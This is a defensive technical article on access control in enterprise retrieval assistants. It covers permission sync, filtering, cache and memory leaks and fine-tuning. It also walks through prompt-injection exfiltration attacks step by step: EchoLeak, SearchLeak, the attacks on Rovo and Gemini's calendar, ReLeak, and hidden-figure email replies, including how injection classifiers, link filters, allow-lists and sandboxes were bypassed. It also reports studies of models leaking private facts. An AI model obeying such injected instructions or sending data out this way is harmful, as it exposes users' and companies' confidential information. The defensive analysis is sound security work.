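An agent can do more with an outdated permission than a person can. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) points out that the exposure grows with the agent's speed as well as with time. Ann might open 20 contracts in an afternoon, while an agent reading one document per second could open 3,600 in an hour. The paper proposes limiting each permission to a set number of operations, such as 50 reads, however fast the agent works.

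Some permission changes don't reach the index automatically. The May 2026 version of Microsoft's SharePoint indexer picks up a changed ACL on a file that has its own permissions, but not a change to permissions that files inherit from a site, library or folder. For inherited permissions, someone has to request a permissions resync and then run the indexer again. If an administrator revokes a group's access to 40 contracts by removing the group from the contracts folder, which is the natural way to do it, the index can keep showing all 40 to that group until someone takes both steps. Earlier preview versions copied a file's ACL only when they first indexed the file.

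If the company's own program sends documents to the index, Microsoft leaves it to that program to update the stored permissions whenever the source changes.

Changes to Ann's groups may take effect at a different speed from changes to a file's ACL. Azure AI Search looks up her groups at each search, so removing her from the purchasing group should take effect quickly. But Microsoft's overview lists group membership among the changes that wait for synchronisation, and its guide to the query filter mentions caching. A company that relies on quick removal should remove a test user from a group and time how long the documents stay visible to that user.

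The engineers on Microsoft's SharePoint project ran their updates on a schedule, and the customer accepted a limited delay. They also suggest having SharePoint send a notification that starts an update as soon as permissions change. The scheduled run is still worth keeping, since a lost notification would otherwise leave the old ACL in place.

### Filtering before or after ranking

A search can exclude the documents Ann isn't allowed to open and rank the rest. It can also rank everything, take the ten best results and drop the forbidden ones. Filtering afterwards is easier to build, but it can leave her with few results or none.

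Ann is allowed to open 12 percent of the company's documents. If access were independent of relevance, each of the ten results would have a 12 percent chance of being open to her, and on average 1.2 would remain. In about 28 percent of searches (0.88^10), none would remain, and the assistant would find nothing even though the index held documents that could help her.

The search would have to fetch about 83 candidates (10 / 0.12) to return ten permitted results on average. It would still return fewer than ten about 45 percent of the time. To return at least ten in 95 percent of searches, it would have to fetch about 130.

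In practice, whether Ann can open a file is related to whether it matches her question. She mostly asks about her own work, and the company has given her access to the files she needs for it, so filtering after the search will usually leave more than 1.2 results. It will leave fewer when the best matches belong to someone else. A question about next year's staffing budget might match a hundred salary files before the first document she may open, and filtering 83 candidates would then leave nothing. A developer who tests the assistant only with questions about people's own work won't notice this problem.

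Fetching more candidates also takes time. According to *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026), a search that filters afterwards does most of its work on vectors the user may not read. A separate index for each role avoids that work but stores a shared vector once per role. With 30 departments, the 200 documents open to everyone would be stored as 6,000 copies.

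Filtering during the search also takes some extra work. Many vector indexes link each vector to its neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the question. When most of the neighbours are forbidden, the search must range more widely to find enough permitted ones. Microsoft still describes filtering inside the search as faster than loading more results into the application and trimming them there.

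Security is another reason to filter early. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls filtering after retrieval the weakest of the common methods, because the forbidden passage has already left the store and only the filter keeps it from the model. It considers the method insufficient on its own for regulated data. In its example, an insurance officer may see only the claims in her own queue. The system filters during the search, applies a second filter afterwards, and keeps the most restricted documents in a separate part of the index. The second filter would be a good place for the live check with the store.

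*Beyond Similarity Search* simulated the kinds of bugs that occur when application code does the filtering. Two of 1,000 queries leaked data, compared with none when the database applied the rule to each row. A difference this small could be chance, and the rate depends on which bugs the simulation included. But at 5,000 questions a day, a rate of 0.2 percent would mean ten leaks.

Filtering the answer is too late once the model has read a passage the user isn't allowed to see. Removing the link to a salary file doesn't remove the salary from the answer, and the model can word the figure so that a comparison with the file won't catch it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard that stops answers from repeating short sequences of the source text. The guard cut copying of 20-token passages to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting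 them along the way, still recovered 48.3 percent of the hidden facts from a small Qwen model.

Liu and colleagues also reviewed 118 papers on defences for RAG. Adaptive attackers recovered protected information in 38 percent of the papers that mainly measured copied text in answers, compared with 4 percent of those that measured whether the system blocked access. Few of the 118 papers tested adaptive attackers, so the 4 percent may partly reflect a lack of testing.

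### Checking every step through a knowledge graph

Some assistants add a knowledge graph to the vector search. The graph links each passage to the people, firms and projects it mentions. After the vector search finds some passages, the software follows these links to other passages, which helps answer questions that draw on several documents.

Suppose Ann's question retrieves the contract with Carl's firm. The contract links to an entry for the firm, which links to Bob's note about an employee dismissed for taking gifts from the firm. Ann is allowed to open the contract but not the note. If the software checks her permissions only during the vector search and then follows the links, the note goes into the prompt.

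Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, measured how often this happens. He generated 1,000 documents for four organisations that shared one system, and asked 350 ordinary questions as an engineer at one of them. With vector search alone, filtered by organisation, nothing leaked. When the software also followed links without checking, it retrieved something the engineer wasn't allowed to see for 334 of the questions, or 95 percent. On average, 16 of the roughly 110 items in the prompt were off limits to the engineer.

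Every leak went from a permitted passage to a shared entry and then to a forbidden passage, without anyone having to plant a document. Even after Thornton removed the shared firms and people he had written into the documents, 93 percent of a set of test questions still led to leaks, because the software also linked passages through details such as dates and sums of money. A better embedding model raised the rate for ordinary questions from 95 to 99 percent, because more relevant passages led to more links.

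The rate depends heavily on the documents. It was about 70 percent on 50,000 Enron emails, with departments treated as separate organisations, and 9 percent on the annual reports of 20 companies. Thornton assigned confidentiality levels to the Enron emails by keyword, so those figures are rough. He counted what reached the prompt, and the models he tested repeated only some of the leaked names in their answers.

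Checking the user's rights at every step reduced the leaks to zero on all three collections. This is to be expected, because the check used the same labels that defined a leak, but it shows that one check in the right place is enough. The check also cut the average prompt from 110 items to 56, although only 16 of the 110 were leaks. It blocked shared entries that had no owner, and probably some useful passages reached through them.

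The same rule applies to any step that fetches more text after the first search. If the assistant opens an attachment, follows a link in a file or loads the whole document around a passage, it has to check Ann's rights again.

### Answer caches, logs, summaries and memory

An answer cache saves time and money by reusing an earlier answer when somebody asks a similar question. If Bob asks about the staffing budget and Ann later asks much the same thing, the cache may give her Bob's answer without running a search. The permission filter runs only during a search, so Ann may receive information from salary files she isn't allowed to read.

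To prevent this, the cache can store with each answer a list of the documents the assistant retrieved for it. It may reuse the answer for Ann only if she is allowed to open all of those documents at that moment. Checking only the documents cited in the answer isn't enough, since others may have shaped it. A separate cache for each user is simpler, though it saves less work.

A separate cache adds to the delay before a revocation takes effect. If the index can be 24 hours out of date and the cache keeps answers for eight hours, Ann could see an answer based on a contract up to 32 hours after losing access to it.

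Logs that record full prompts, which developers use to investigate bad answers, are an easily overlooked copy of the documents. They contain every passage the assistant retrieved, including salaries and contract prices, and any engineer with access to the log can read them. Logging document IDs instead of text is often enough, because an engineer with the right permissions can look up the originals. Users' questions may be sensitive too. The *SoK* on privacy in RAG by Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, which reviews 72 papers, lists what users type among the data a system may later leak.

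Saved summaries can get the wrong ACL from the start. If the assistant summarises supplier contracts and saves the summary in the marketing department's shared folder, the summary normally inherits the folder's permissions. The indexing program copies those permissions correctly, and search then shows the contract prices to everyone in marketing. The assistant should give the summary an ACL no wider than those of its sources, and record the sources so that anyone who later loses access to one of them also loses access to the summary.

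Some assistants also have a memory, meaning notes from earlier conversations that the software adds to later prompts. If the assistant noted the price in Carl's contract while Ann worked in purchasing, the note remains after she moves. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that removing a document from the index leaves its influence in cached prompts and summaries, and in any model trained on it. A planted document, like the fake sales report in *ConfusedPilot*, can likewise keep affecting answers after it is deleted.

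To solve this, the software has to check whether a note is still valid each time it reads the note. Checking where the note came from isn't enough. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of five memory systems, gives the example of a withdrawn company policy. The record is genuine and comes from a trusted source, so it passes any check of its origin. For Ann's note, the software has to look up the contract and check whether she may still open it.

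Deleting a document can leave copies as well. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) distinguishes between hiding a vector from searches, which takes effect immediately, and erasing it. The hidden vector may stay in the index's storage for some time, and snapshots and exports can keep it even longer. The paper concludes that access control has to continue until the last copy is gone.

A program trained to do so can sometimes reconstruct part of the text from a leftover vector. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment on vectors that an index had marked as deleted but not removed. The reconstructed text scored 0.207 for overlap with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. Clinical notes scored only 0.009, but the program was poor at medical language, so the low score doesn't show that the notes were safe. This attack requires access to the index's storage, which Ann doesn't have but an administrator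 or a thief with a backup might. Rebuilding the index removes its leftover vectors, but not those in older backups.

### Files shared too widely at the source

Suppose somebody in personnel gave the whole company access to a salary folder so that one manager could open it, and never changed it back. The index copies the ACL correctly, Ann's token is valid, and the filter correctly allows her to read the files, so the assistant tells her what Bob earns.

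The folder may have gone unnoticed for years among the 1,200 documents Ann can open, until one of her questions led the assistant to it. Querying the store live doesn't help, because the permissions there also give her access.

Sensitivity labels can protect some of these files because they don't depend on the folder. When a company uses Microsoft's labels with Azure AI Search, the service returns a document only if the label's rules also allow it. If the salary files carry a label reserved for personnel, Ann doesn't get them even from an open folder. But somebody has to apply the labels before indexing, and a person who shares a folder carelessly may also be careless about labeling its contents.

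The lasting fix is to search for sensitive subjects, as Harang suggests, and then correct the permissions at the source. An administrator would normally do this by removing the whole-company group from the folder. Microsoft's SharePoint indexer doesn't pick up that kind of change by itself, so the salary files would remain visible through the assistant. The administrator also has to request the resync, run the indexer, and clear any cached answers that drew on the files.

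## Checking the rights of everyone who will see the answer

Suppose every ACL is correct, the index is up to date, and the assistant reads with Ann's rights. Bob emails Ann to arrange a meeting, and she asks the assistant to draft a reply. The store checks only Ann's rights, so the assistant can read any of her 1,200 documents. But Bob will read the reply, and he is allowed to open only 300 of those documents.

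### A reply that carries a hidden figure

*Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, describes an attack that uses this gap. An assistant has indexed the user's mailbox. When she asks it to draft a reply, it searches the mailbox using both her request and the email she is answering. The attacker can only send her an email and can't read any of her mail or documents.

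In Ann's case, Bob would hide an instruction in his email for the assistant to look up a confidential figure, such as a project's revenue, and encode it in an ordinary detail of the reply. Because the search also uses Bob's words, it retrieves a message containing the figure. The LLM then writes a short, polite answer in which one harmless-looking detail stands for the revenue. Ann reads the draft, finds nothing wrong and sends it to Bob, who knows which detail to look at.

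Bhatt and colleagues present this as a worked example and don't report how often a current model would follow the injected instructions. Their point about human review holds however often the attack works, because Ann can stop a leak only if she recognises it, and the draft contains no revenue figure. A filter that scans outgoing mail for financial data would miss the leak for the same reason.

Screening the incoming email is difficult too, because Ann's manager might legitimately email her to ask for the same figure in much the same words. The two requests differ in who will receive the answer, so Bhatt and colleagues check the recipient's rights.

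### Retrieving only what every participant may open

Under this rule, the assistant may put a document into the prompt only if everyone involved in the interaction is allowed to open it. If Ann replies to Bob and copies a third colleague, the system checks all three. If several people are writing a document together, it checks everyone who can read that document.

For a reply from Ann to Bob, the assistant can therefore retrieve only documents in

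A(Ann) ∩ A(Bob),

with one more intersection for each further recipient. Every document in this set is one that Bob may open, so nothing can leak to him, however the LLM behaves. His hidden instruction might still work, but the assistant could only send him facts from documents he can already read.

| Who will see the answer | Documents the assistant may use |
|---|---|
| Ann | 1,200 |
| Ann and Bob | 300 |
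| Ann and every other employee | 200 |
| Ann and Carl | 0 |

When Ann writes to Bob, the rule keeps the assistant from using three quarters of her documents. This makes no difference if Bob asks about the travel rules. But if he asks when the contract with Carl's firm runs out, the assistant can't answer, although Ann could tell him in one line.

The rule works worst with outsiders. If Carl asks when his own firm's contract ends, the assistant can't use the contract to answer because the ACL doesn't list him, even though his firm signed it and presumably has a copy. The assistant could still use earlier mail between Ann and Carl if the system counts a message's sender and recipients as people who may open it. That mail would be enough for many routine replies to suppliers.

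The software also has to identify every recipient, which includes expanding a mailing list into its members. If Ann adds Carl to the copy line after the assistant has written the draft, the software has to check whether Carl may read the documents used in it. As with the nightly summaries, it should also start each reply with an empty prompt, so that the prompt contains nothing from Ann's earlier questions when the LLM writes to Bob.

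### When the user wants to share

An ACL records who may open a file, but not what Ann may tell people. Telling suppliers their renewal dates is part of her job, and a strict version of the rule would stop the assistant from helping her do it.

Bhatt and colleagues allow an exception when Ann reviews each draft. The assistant may then use a document that a recipient can't open, provided Ann explicitly consents. If the assistant sends mail without review, it has to leave the document out.

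Ann has to consent before the document enters the prompt. Approving the finished draft isn't enough, since she would also approve the draft with the hidden figure. The assistant's request should name the document and the recipient, for example by asking whether it may use the contract with Carl's firm in a reply to Carl. If she agrees, Carl can learn something from one document instead of 1,200. A request to use a revenue report in a reply to Bob about a meeting would look odd and might well alert Ann to the attack.

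Ann may come to approve such requests out of habit, though she will see fewer of them than if the assistant asked about every file. If she lets the LLM read the contract to find its renewal date, it will also see the price and may mention it. She is allowed to open the contracts of Carl's competitors but should not show them to Carl. The company should switch the exception off for documents like these.

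### Leaving the decision to the model

*Contextual Candour* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that filtering whole documents is too coarse because one document can mix sensitive and harmless facts. It proposes that the LLM adjust the detail of its answer to the recipient's authorisation. Bob might then learn that the contract ends in spring but not what it costs.

This would be more useful than leaving the contract out, if models did it reliably. Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) tested something close to it in *MuPPET*. They generated 562 group chats among coworkers, in which an LLM spoke for one employee. The model's notes mixed a private fact, such as an illness, with practical wishes, such as a lighter workload. Each chat ended with a question that the model could answer from the wishes alone.

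In one comparison, the researchers told the models who must not learn the private fact. GPT-5.5 revealed it in 14.2 percent of cases when only one person would read the answer, and in 26.7 percent when the whole group would. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 9.9 and 23.5 percent. Six of the seven models leaked more when the whole group would read the answer.

Without that note, GPT-5.5 leaked in 49.0 percent of the chats. Strict privacy instructions cut this to 9.3 percent, but the share of useful answers fell from 82.0 to 65.8 percent. The exact figures are uncertain because the chats were synthetic and another LLM counted the leaks. Newer models may do better, but nobody in these chats was attacking the assistant.

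Ruzzetti and colleagues also asked the models who was in each chat, who already knew the private fact, and whether it was suitable for the group. In most leaks by the strongest models, the model either misjudged whether the fact was suitable or answered all these questions correctly and revealed the fact anyway.

The format of the prompt may make this harder. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, note that chat models normally have one role marker for all users. If Ann and Bob share a chat, their messages arrive under the same marker, and the model can tell them apart only by the names in the text. In one of the study's tests, models had to guard confidential data, such as salaries, while some users falsely claimed to have permission to see it. Across the 26 models tested, protection tended to weaken as the conversation went on.

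An LLM's discretion is therefore useful for documents that Ann has agreed to share, but it can't replace the check on retrieval. If a company needs finer control, it can split the documents. For example, if purchasing keeps the renewal dates in a separate list that personnel may open, the assistant can tell Bob the date without reading the price.

### Fine-tuned models as copies of documents

A company can also fine-tune an LLM, which means training it further, on the company's own documents. The model learns the company's terms and habits and needs less retrieved text in each prompt. But it may repeat confidential passages, word for word or in paraphrase. A search filter can't prevent this, because the model is in effect another copy of the documents and can answer without a search.

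Bhatt and colleagues argue that the usual remedies don't stop a model from revealing the contents of documents that the user may not open. A filter on the answers can't detect whether a sentence came from such a document. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the model, still allows some leakage. Its standard form also protects only one record at a time, so it may not protect a pay policy that appears in hundreds of related files.

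Their rule for fine-tuning is that a user may use the model only if she may open every document in its training set. To find sets of users and documents that satisfy this rule, they draw the access control lists (ACLs) as a graph, with users and groups on one side, documents on the other, and a line wherever an ACL grants access. A biclique is a set of users and a set of documents in which every user has a line to every document. A model trained on the documents in a biclique is safe for the users in it.

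Suppose the company has 400 employees, of whom 40 work in purchasing with the same access as Ann and 10 work in personnel with the same access as Bob. Some of the possible models are:

| Users of the model | Documents all of them may open | Users × documents |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 employees | 200 | 80,000 |
| The 40 in purchasing | 1,200 | 48,000 |
| The 50 in purchasing and personnel | 300 | 15,000 |
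| The 10 in personnel | 900 | 9,000 |

If an administrator names the users in advance, the software only has to collect the documents that all of them may open. Otherwise, Bhatt and colleagues look for the biclique with the largest product in the last column. No known method finds it quickly in every case, so they use a shortcut. For each distinct ACL, the program collects every document that everyone on it may open, then adds anyone else who may open all those documents. It keeps the biclique with the largest product.

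In this example, the method would choose the model for all 400 employees, which could answer questions about the holiday policy but not about contracts. The method therefore lets the administrator set minimum numbers of users and documents. With a minimum of 1,000 documents, it would choose the purchasing model. Microsoft offers customers a first version of this method in a product called Copilot Tuning.

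Some changes in access are hard to apply to a fine-tuned model. If Ann moves to marketing, the company can withdraw the purchasing model from her. But if it restricts one of the 1,200 training documents to five buyers, the other 35 must stop using the model until somebody trains a new one without that document.

The rule for recipients also applies to the model. When Ann writes to Bob, the assistant can't use the purchasing model, even if it retrieves only documents they can both open. It could use the model trained for all employees. For a reply to Carl, it has to use a general model that wasn't trained on company files.

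### Group chats and channels

In a group chat, the assistant's answer reaches everyone at once. A Microsoft feature in public preview lets people add Copilot to a chat in Teams, the company's messaging program. Copilot reads with the rights of whoever asks the question. It posts the answer immediately if it used only the web or if every member is allowed to open the sources. Otherwise, it first shows the answer to the asker, who approves or rejects it. Answers that may draw on Copilot's memory of the asker also need this approval.

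This keeps all 1,200 of Ann's documents available, but she approves the answer only after the LLM has read them. Here too, she could miss a figure disguised as it was in the email attack. If she rejects the answer, everyone in the chat sees a message that Copilot couldn't share a response. Bob can then infer that Ann has access to something on the subject that other members lack.

People can also start a group chat from a private conversation with Copilot and bring up to ten messages into it. Copilot wrote any answers among them for one reader, so before sharing them, someone should check that the new members have the right to see the sources.

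Glean, which sells workplace search, made a stricter choice for its assistant in Slack, another messaging program. According to Glean's *Enable Public Mode*, public replies use only broadly shared content, such as files that anyone in the organisation can find and open. A user who wants more can request a private answer that draws on restricted sources and post it by hand. According to Glean's *Technical reference*, the assistant does not respond in channels that include external members.

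In a channel with only Ann and Bob, this method would use 200 documents where the all-participants rule would allow 300. One customer objects to such omissions in *Make Slack Option C follows with SharePoint permissions at document folder level*, where the assistant left out files that everyone in the channel could already open. The suggested solution was to open the SharePoint site to the whole company. That would be a bad trade, because it would permanently widen access to the files to improve answers in one channel.

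Still, Glean's method has an advantage in channels whose membership changes. A colleague who joins next month can usually scroll back through old answers, and nobody checked her rights when the assistant wrote them. If those answers used only documents open to every employee, any employee who joins may read them. With the all-participants rule, the channel would have to hide older answers from her or check whether she may read their sources.

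Glean's administrators can instead set an agent to use the requesting user's permissions. Public replies can then leak private information to Bob again, unless something else checks the other readers' permissions. Glean's *Respond in Slack channels* explains that the list of sources can also show the title and link of a private document, though not its text, to people who can't open it.

Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, uses a service account in public Slack channels. In *My agent is not able to reply using the knowledge base* (noreen.magsumbol, 2025), a user asked why Rovo couldn't answer in Slack. An Atlassian employee suspected the service account's permissions and advised giving it access only to pages that anyone in the organisation may see. That limit makes the account safe for a channel of employees, but the administrator has to maintain the limit by hand.

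### Calendar events and shared documents

An assistant can also reveal information by saving it where other people can read it. The planted calendar invitation for Google's Gemini, which the security company Miggo disclosed in January 2026, worked this way. The Hacker News reports that when the user asked about her schedule, the invitation made Gemini summarise all her meetings for a particular day. Gemini put the summary in the description of a new calendar event and gave her a harmless reply. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event and read about her private meetings.

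The user's own rights covered every step, since she was allowed to read her meetings and add events to her calendar. The assistant did not have to contact an outside server, so blocking such servers would not have stopped the leak. It happened because more people could see the new event than could see the meetings it described.

To apply the all-participants rule, the calendar software would have to check who can see the new event before Gemini writes the description, and withhold any meeting that one of those people can't open. A simpler measure is to make every event the assistant creates private until the user shares it. Ordinary code, not the LLM, has to control that setting.

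Bhatt and colleagues describe a similar attack on documents that several people write together. Bob hides an instruction in a shared draft. When Ann asks the assistant to improve the text, the assistant puts a fact from her files into a plausible sentence, and Bob reads it the next time he opens the draft. To prevent this, the assistant has to check the rights of everyone who can read the draft, including people who have never edited it.

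## Stopping data the user may read from reaching an attacker

Suppose Carl's email gets the assistant to look up a competitor's prices and send them to his server. The store checks Ann's token at every read. She is allowed to open the email because it is in her own mailbox, and the competitor's contract because buying is her job. Every check correctly allows the read, so the checks don't stop the prices from reaching Carl.

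Limiting the assistant's access to the 40 supplier contracts can't stop their contents from reaching an attacker, because the assistant has to read them to answer the user's questions. To protect the contracts, a developer has to control what other text the model reads with them and where its output can go.

### Willison's three conditions

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three things an assistant must have before an attacker can steal data through it: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Ann's assistant has all three if it reads the contracts, reads Carl's email and can load a picture from the web. If it could show her only plain text, Carl's instruction could not make it send anything out. If it read only Carl's mail and public web pages, there would be little worth stealing.

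The three conditions can come from different products. Willison worries about MCP because it encourages people to combine tools from many developers. The developer of the mail tool can't know that Ann has also installed one that opens web pages. A single tool can also meet all three conditions. GitHub's official MCP server could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone may file, and could publish proposed changes that the attacker could read.

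"Externally" has to include every place the attacker can read. The attack that planted a calendar invitation for Gemini sent data to the attacker through a calendar event, without contacting any outside server.

Willison says vendors promptly fixed almost all the earlier cases, usually by closing the outbound channel. This stops the theft, but the model is still as easy to hijack as before, so the attack works again when another channel is open. This has now happened several times with Microsoft 365 Copilot.

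### EchoLeak and the address of a picture

Chat assistants often write their answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks to produce headings, links and images. When an answer contains an image, the browser requests it from the given address without asking the user. An address can carry extra text, and the server that receives the request normally records the whole address. If the model puts a contract price into the address of an image on Carl's server, Ann's browser sends Carl the price.

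EchoLeak, the no-click attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Goldman reported, used this channel. The research group Aim Labs found the flaw and published it on 11 June 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Ravia (2025) gives the group's own account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

The attack began with an email, which anyone could send. To make Copilot retrieve it, the researchers wrote a long message with sections on many office subjects, such as leave and induction, and repeated the instructions in each. If the search split the email into passages, each passage could match a different question. The researchers didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so they couldn't tune the text to it as Chang and colleagues did. Copilot still retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

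Four protections then failed. Microsoft ran a classifier to keep injected instructions away from the model, but the researchers phrased the email as advice to its human reader and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through. Copilot also deleted outside links and images from its answers, but it missed those written in a less common form of Markdown.

The third protection was a content security policy, a browser-enforced list of the domains from which Copilot's page may load images. The researchers' server wasn't on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and one Teams address would fetch any other address included in the request. The browser sent its request to Teams, and Teams' server passed the data on to the researchers' server. Finally, the email told its reader not to refer to it, so Copilot didn't cite it as a source.

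*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, describes the same chain, in which the attack got past the classifier and the link filter, then used automatic image loading and the Teams relay. The attacker needed all four gaps, so fixing any one would have stopped this version of the attack, but a later version might still have worked.

EchoLeak could expose anything in the model's prompt, including earlier messages in the chat and documents that Copilot had fetched with the user's rights. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. To the researchers' knowledge, administrators could not have prevented the attack through Copilot's settings. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the researchers published, but Ravia doesn't say how.

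### SearchLeak and Bing

A year later, the security company Varonis got data out through another address on Copilot's list. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a one-click attack that needs no planted document. The victim clicks a link to Microsoft's own site with the attacker's text in the search field, and Copilot's enterprise search takes the text as instructions and looks through her mail.

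Microsoft neutralised images in Copilot's answers only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed each answer as it arrived, so it requested the images before they were neutralised.

The request went to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which the content security policy permitted. When a user searches by picture, Bing's server fetches the picture from whatever address the user supplies. In the demonstration, Bing's server requested an address on the researchers' server that contained the title of one of the victim's emails. Leaking a title can be harmful because many services put login codes in their email titles.

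Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* says there were no reports of anyone using it in a real attack.

### Rovo's tool for opening web pages

Atlassian's Rovo works across the company's products, including Jira, which tracks tickets, and Confluence, which holds documents. In August 2026 the security company PromptArmor published an attack on Rovo that didn't need the browser.

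In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, the user uploads a guide she found online, which contains hidden instructions, and asks Rovo to organise her Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, adds what it finds to an address on the attacker's site, and opens that address with its tool for reading web pages. The site's log then contains the tickets and documents. Rovo never asks for approval, and if the user reopens the chat later, she sees only sensible suggestions for her tickets.

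Rall and colleagues had built much the same attack in their laboratory assistant in 2025. In Rovo, an administrator can turn off web search for the whole organisation, but the attack still worked with search off because the setting did not disable the tool that opens search results.

Besides the uploaded file, PromptArmor lists support tickets and outside services connected to Rovo as possible entry points, so a user who never uploads a stranger's file could still be exposed. Rovo also displayed Markdown images from its answers, which is a second way to send data out.

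PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May. Atlassian thanked PromptArmor and opened a case, then sent nothing further for more than two months. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its report. PromptArmor demonstrated the attack on its own data and named no customer who had lost any.

### ReLeak's three ways out of Copilot

Aim Labs became part of the network security company Cato Networks in 2025. On 3 December 2026 its researchers published a second set of attacks on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes them as three zero-click data exfiltration chains, which don't require the victim to click anything.

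Each chain starts with an email, as EchoLeak did. The employee doesn't have to open it, because Copilot reads it while handling some normal request. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts, and Microsoft's protections against injected instructions failed to stop them. The three chains use different outbound channels:

| Outbound channel | How the data leaves | Date of Microsoft's patch |
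|---|---|---|
| Code sandbox | Copilot runs a program that contacts the attacker's server | 17 September |
| Generated files | Copilot saves a file containing an address, and Microsoft's servers open the address | 11 November |
| Images | Copilot writes an image address, and Bing fetches it | 15 November |

The generated files are the hardest of these for a user to notice. Copilot saves a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with the confidential data in a link. Microsoft's background software then processes the file and opens the link. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that this can happen after the chat has ended. The browser's list of permitted domains doesn't block the request, because the browser doesn't make it.

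Copilot runs code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Microsoft's documentation said blocked outgoing traffic. The researchers found ways around the block. Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, a Japanese report, describes how another team, from the security company Rubrik, hid instructions in a document earlier in the year, escaped the sandbox and could then send Copilot any further requests it liked. The sandbox had no internet connection, but the machine it ran on did. Microsoft fixed that flaw in April 2026, five months before it patched the sandbox again.

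The image channel also has a precedent in SearchLeak, though Bing may not have used the same function both times. In each case, Microsoft had closed one route but left another open that could be used for the same purpose.

According to Punto Informatico, Cato reported the three flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August. The image flaw therefore stayed open for 87 to 109 days after that report. During that time, the victim's own permissions were one of the few remaining limits on the damage, because an attacker could take only what the victim could open.

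Cato knew of no affected customers. These reports contain no named victims, but that is only partly reassuring, because an attack of this kind leaves little for the victim to find. The chat looks normal, the store's log records Ann's assistant reading Ann's files, and the request to the attacker's server may come from a machine that belongs to Microsoft. Mascellino's report on phishing emails with hidden instructions shows that criminals are at least trying prompt injection.

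### Restricting where data can go

The obvious measure is to let the assistant contact only a fixed list of addresses. NVIDIA's testers recommend applying such a list to all of an agent's network traffic. They would limit it to the addresses the agent's tasks require and enforce it at every boundary with software the agent can't change. Such lists made their attacks slower and less reliable, but the testers still extracted passwords and tokens by getting the agent to print them in the chat. Carl couldn't use this method because he can't see Ann's chat, but Bob could if he were able to talk to an agent that holds Ann's credentials.

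EchoLeak and SearchLeak got past a list of this kind, so its contents matter. Copilot's list had nearly 30 entries in 2025. One of them covered every site on SharePoint, including any that an attacker might set up, and the researchers' first working relay did use a SharePoint site of their own. (It required the victim to accept an invitation, so they kept looking and found Teams.)

A permitted address is dangerous if the server behind it fetches other addresses on request, forwards visitors elsewhere, or lets outsiders see its logs. Varonis advises companies to review their lists for servers that fetch whatever address a user supplies. Permitting exact addresses instead of whole domains is safer still. If the assistant needs the company's logo, the company can permit only that file's address and reject any address with extra text attached.

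The restriction also has to cover every program that handles the output, which in Ann's case means her browser, the assistant's tools, the sandbox, and any server that later opens a saved file. Willison (2026) describes a case in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. The email could contain images from outside servers, and the mail program requested them when the user opened it, even though the user was the only recipient.

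That case also shows why limiting how much text an address can hold isn't enough. Microsoft's OneDrive can create download links that work without a sign-in. An attacker who obtains one of these links, perhaps a hundred characters long, can download the entire file.

Filtering dangerous formatting out of the answer is less reliable than putting a rule on the request itself. A page can make a browser request an image in many ways, and the filter's author has to think of all of them, while a rule on the request doesn't depend on how the page is written. EchoLeak got past one such filter with an uncommon link format. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes another, in a Copilot feature that previewed web pages. It removed image tags but not background images, which a page's style sheet can also load.

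The application must also filter the model's answer before displaying it. In SearchLeak, the filter ran a moment after the browser had sent the data, so Varonis recommends treating the answer as untrusted while it is still arriving.

Strict lists are most limiting when an assistant has to read the web, because it can't list in advance every page it may need. A common compromise is to let it open only addresses that it found somewhere, not ones it composed. This would have stopped the attack on Rovo, where the tool opened addresses that the model had just assembled. But if Carl's email contained ten addresses, one for each digit, the model could spell out a price by opening them in the right order, without composing any. The assistant therefore shouldn't treat addresses as safe merely because it found them in Carl's email.

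If the assistant only answers questions about contracts, the user loses little. Ann gets no pictures in her answers and has to copy outside links by hand. In return, Carl's figure in the earlier tables falls from 1,200 to zero, provided the developer's inventory includes every channel. The history of Copilot suggests that such inventories usually miss one.

### Keeping outside mail away from private files

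Ravia argues that the real fault in EchoLeak came earlier, when an email from outside the company could direct the model to use the company's internal data. He calls this an "LLM scope violation" and compares the email to a program with few rights that uses the rights of a more powerful program, the same problem as in Hardy's compiler example.

A developer can make sure that no prompt contains both private data and text an attacker could have written. When Ann asks about a contract, the assistant searches the company's files but not her email. When she asks for a summary of Carl's email, the assistant starts a separate run with an empty prompt, adds the email, and gives the run no access to files or tools. Carl's instruction may still spoil the summary, but it can't make the model reveal contracts, because that run has no access to them.

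This works even if the model obeys every instruction it reads and an outbound channel is open. But it makes the model much less useful, because people often want to compare what a supplier wrote with what the company has on file. For example, the model would have to read both documents to answer "Does Carl's new offer match the contract?"

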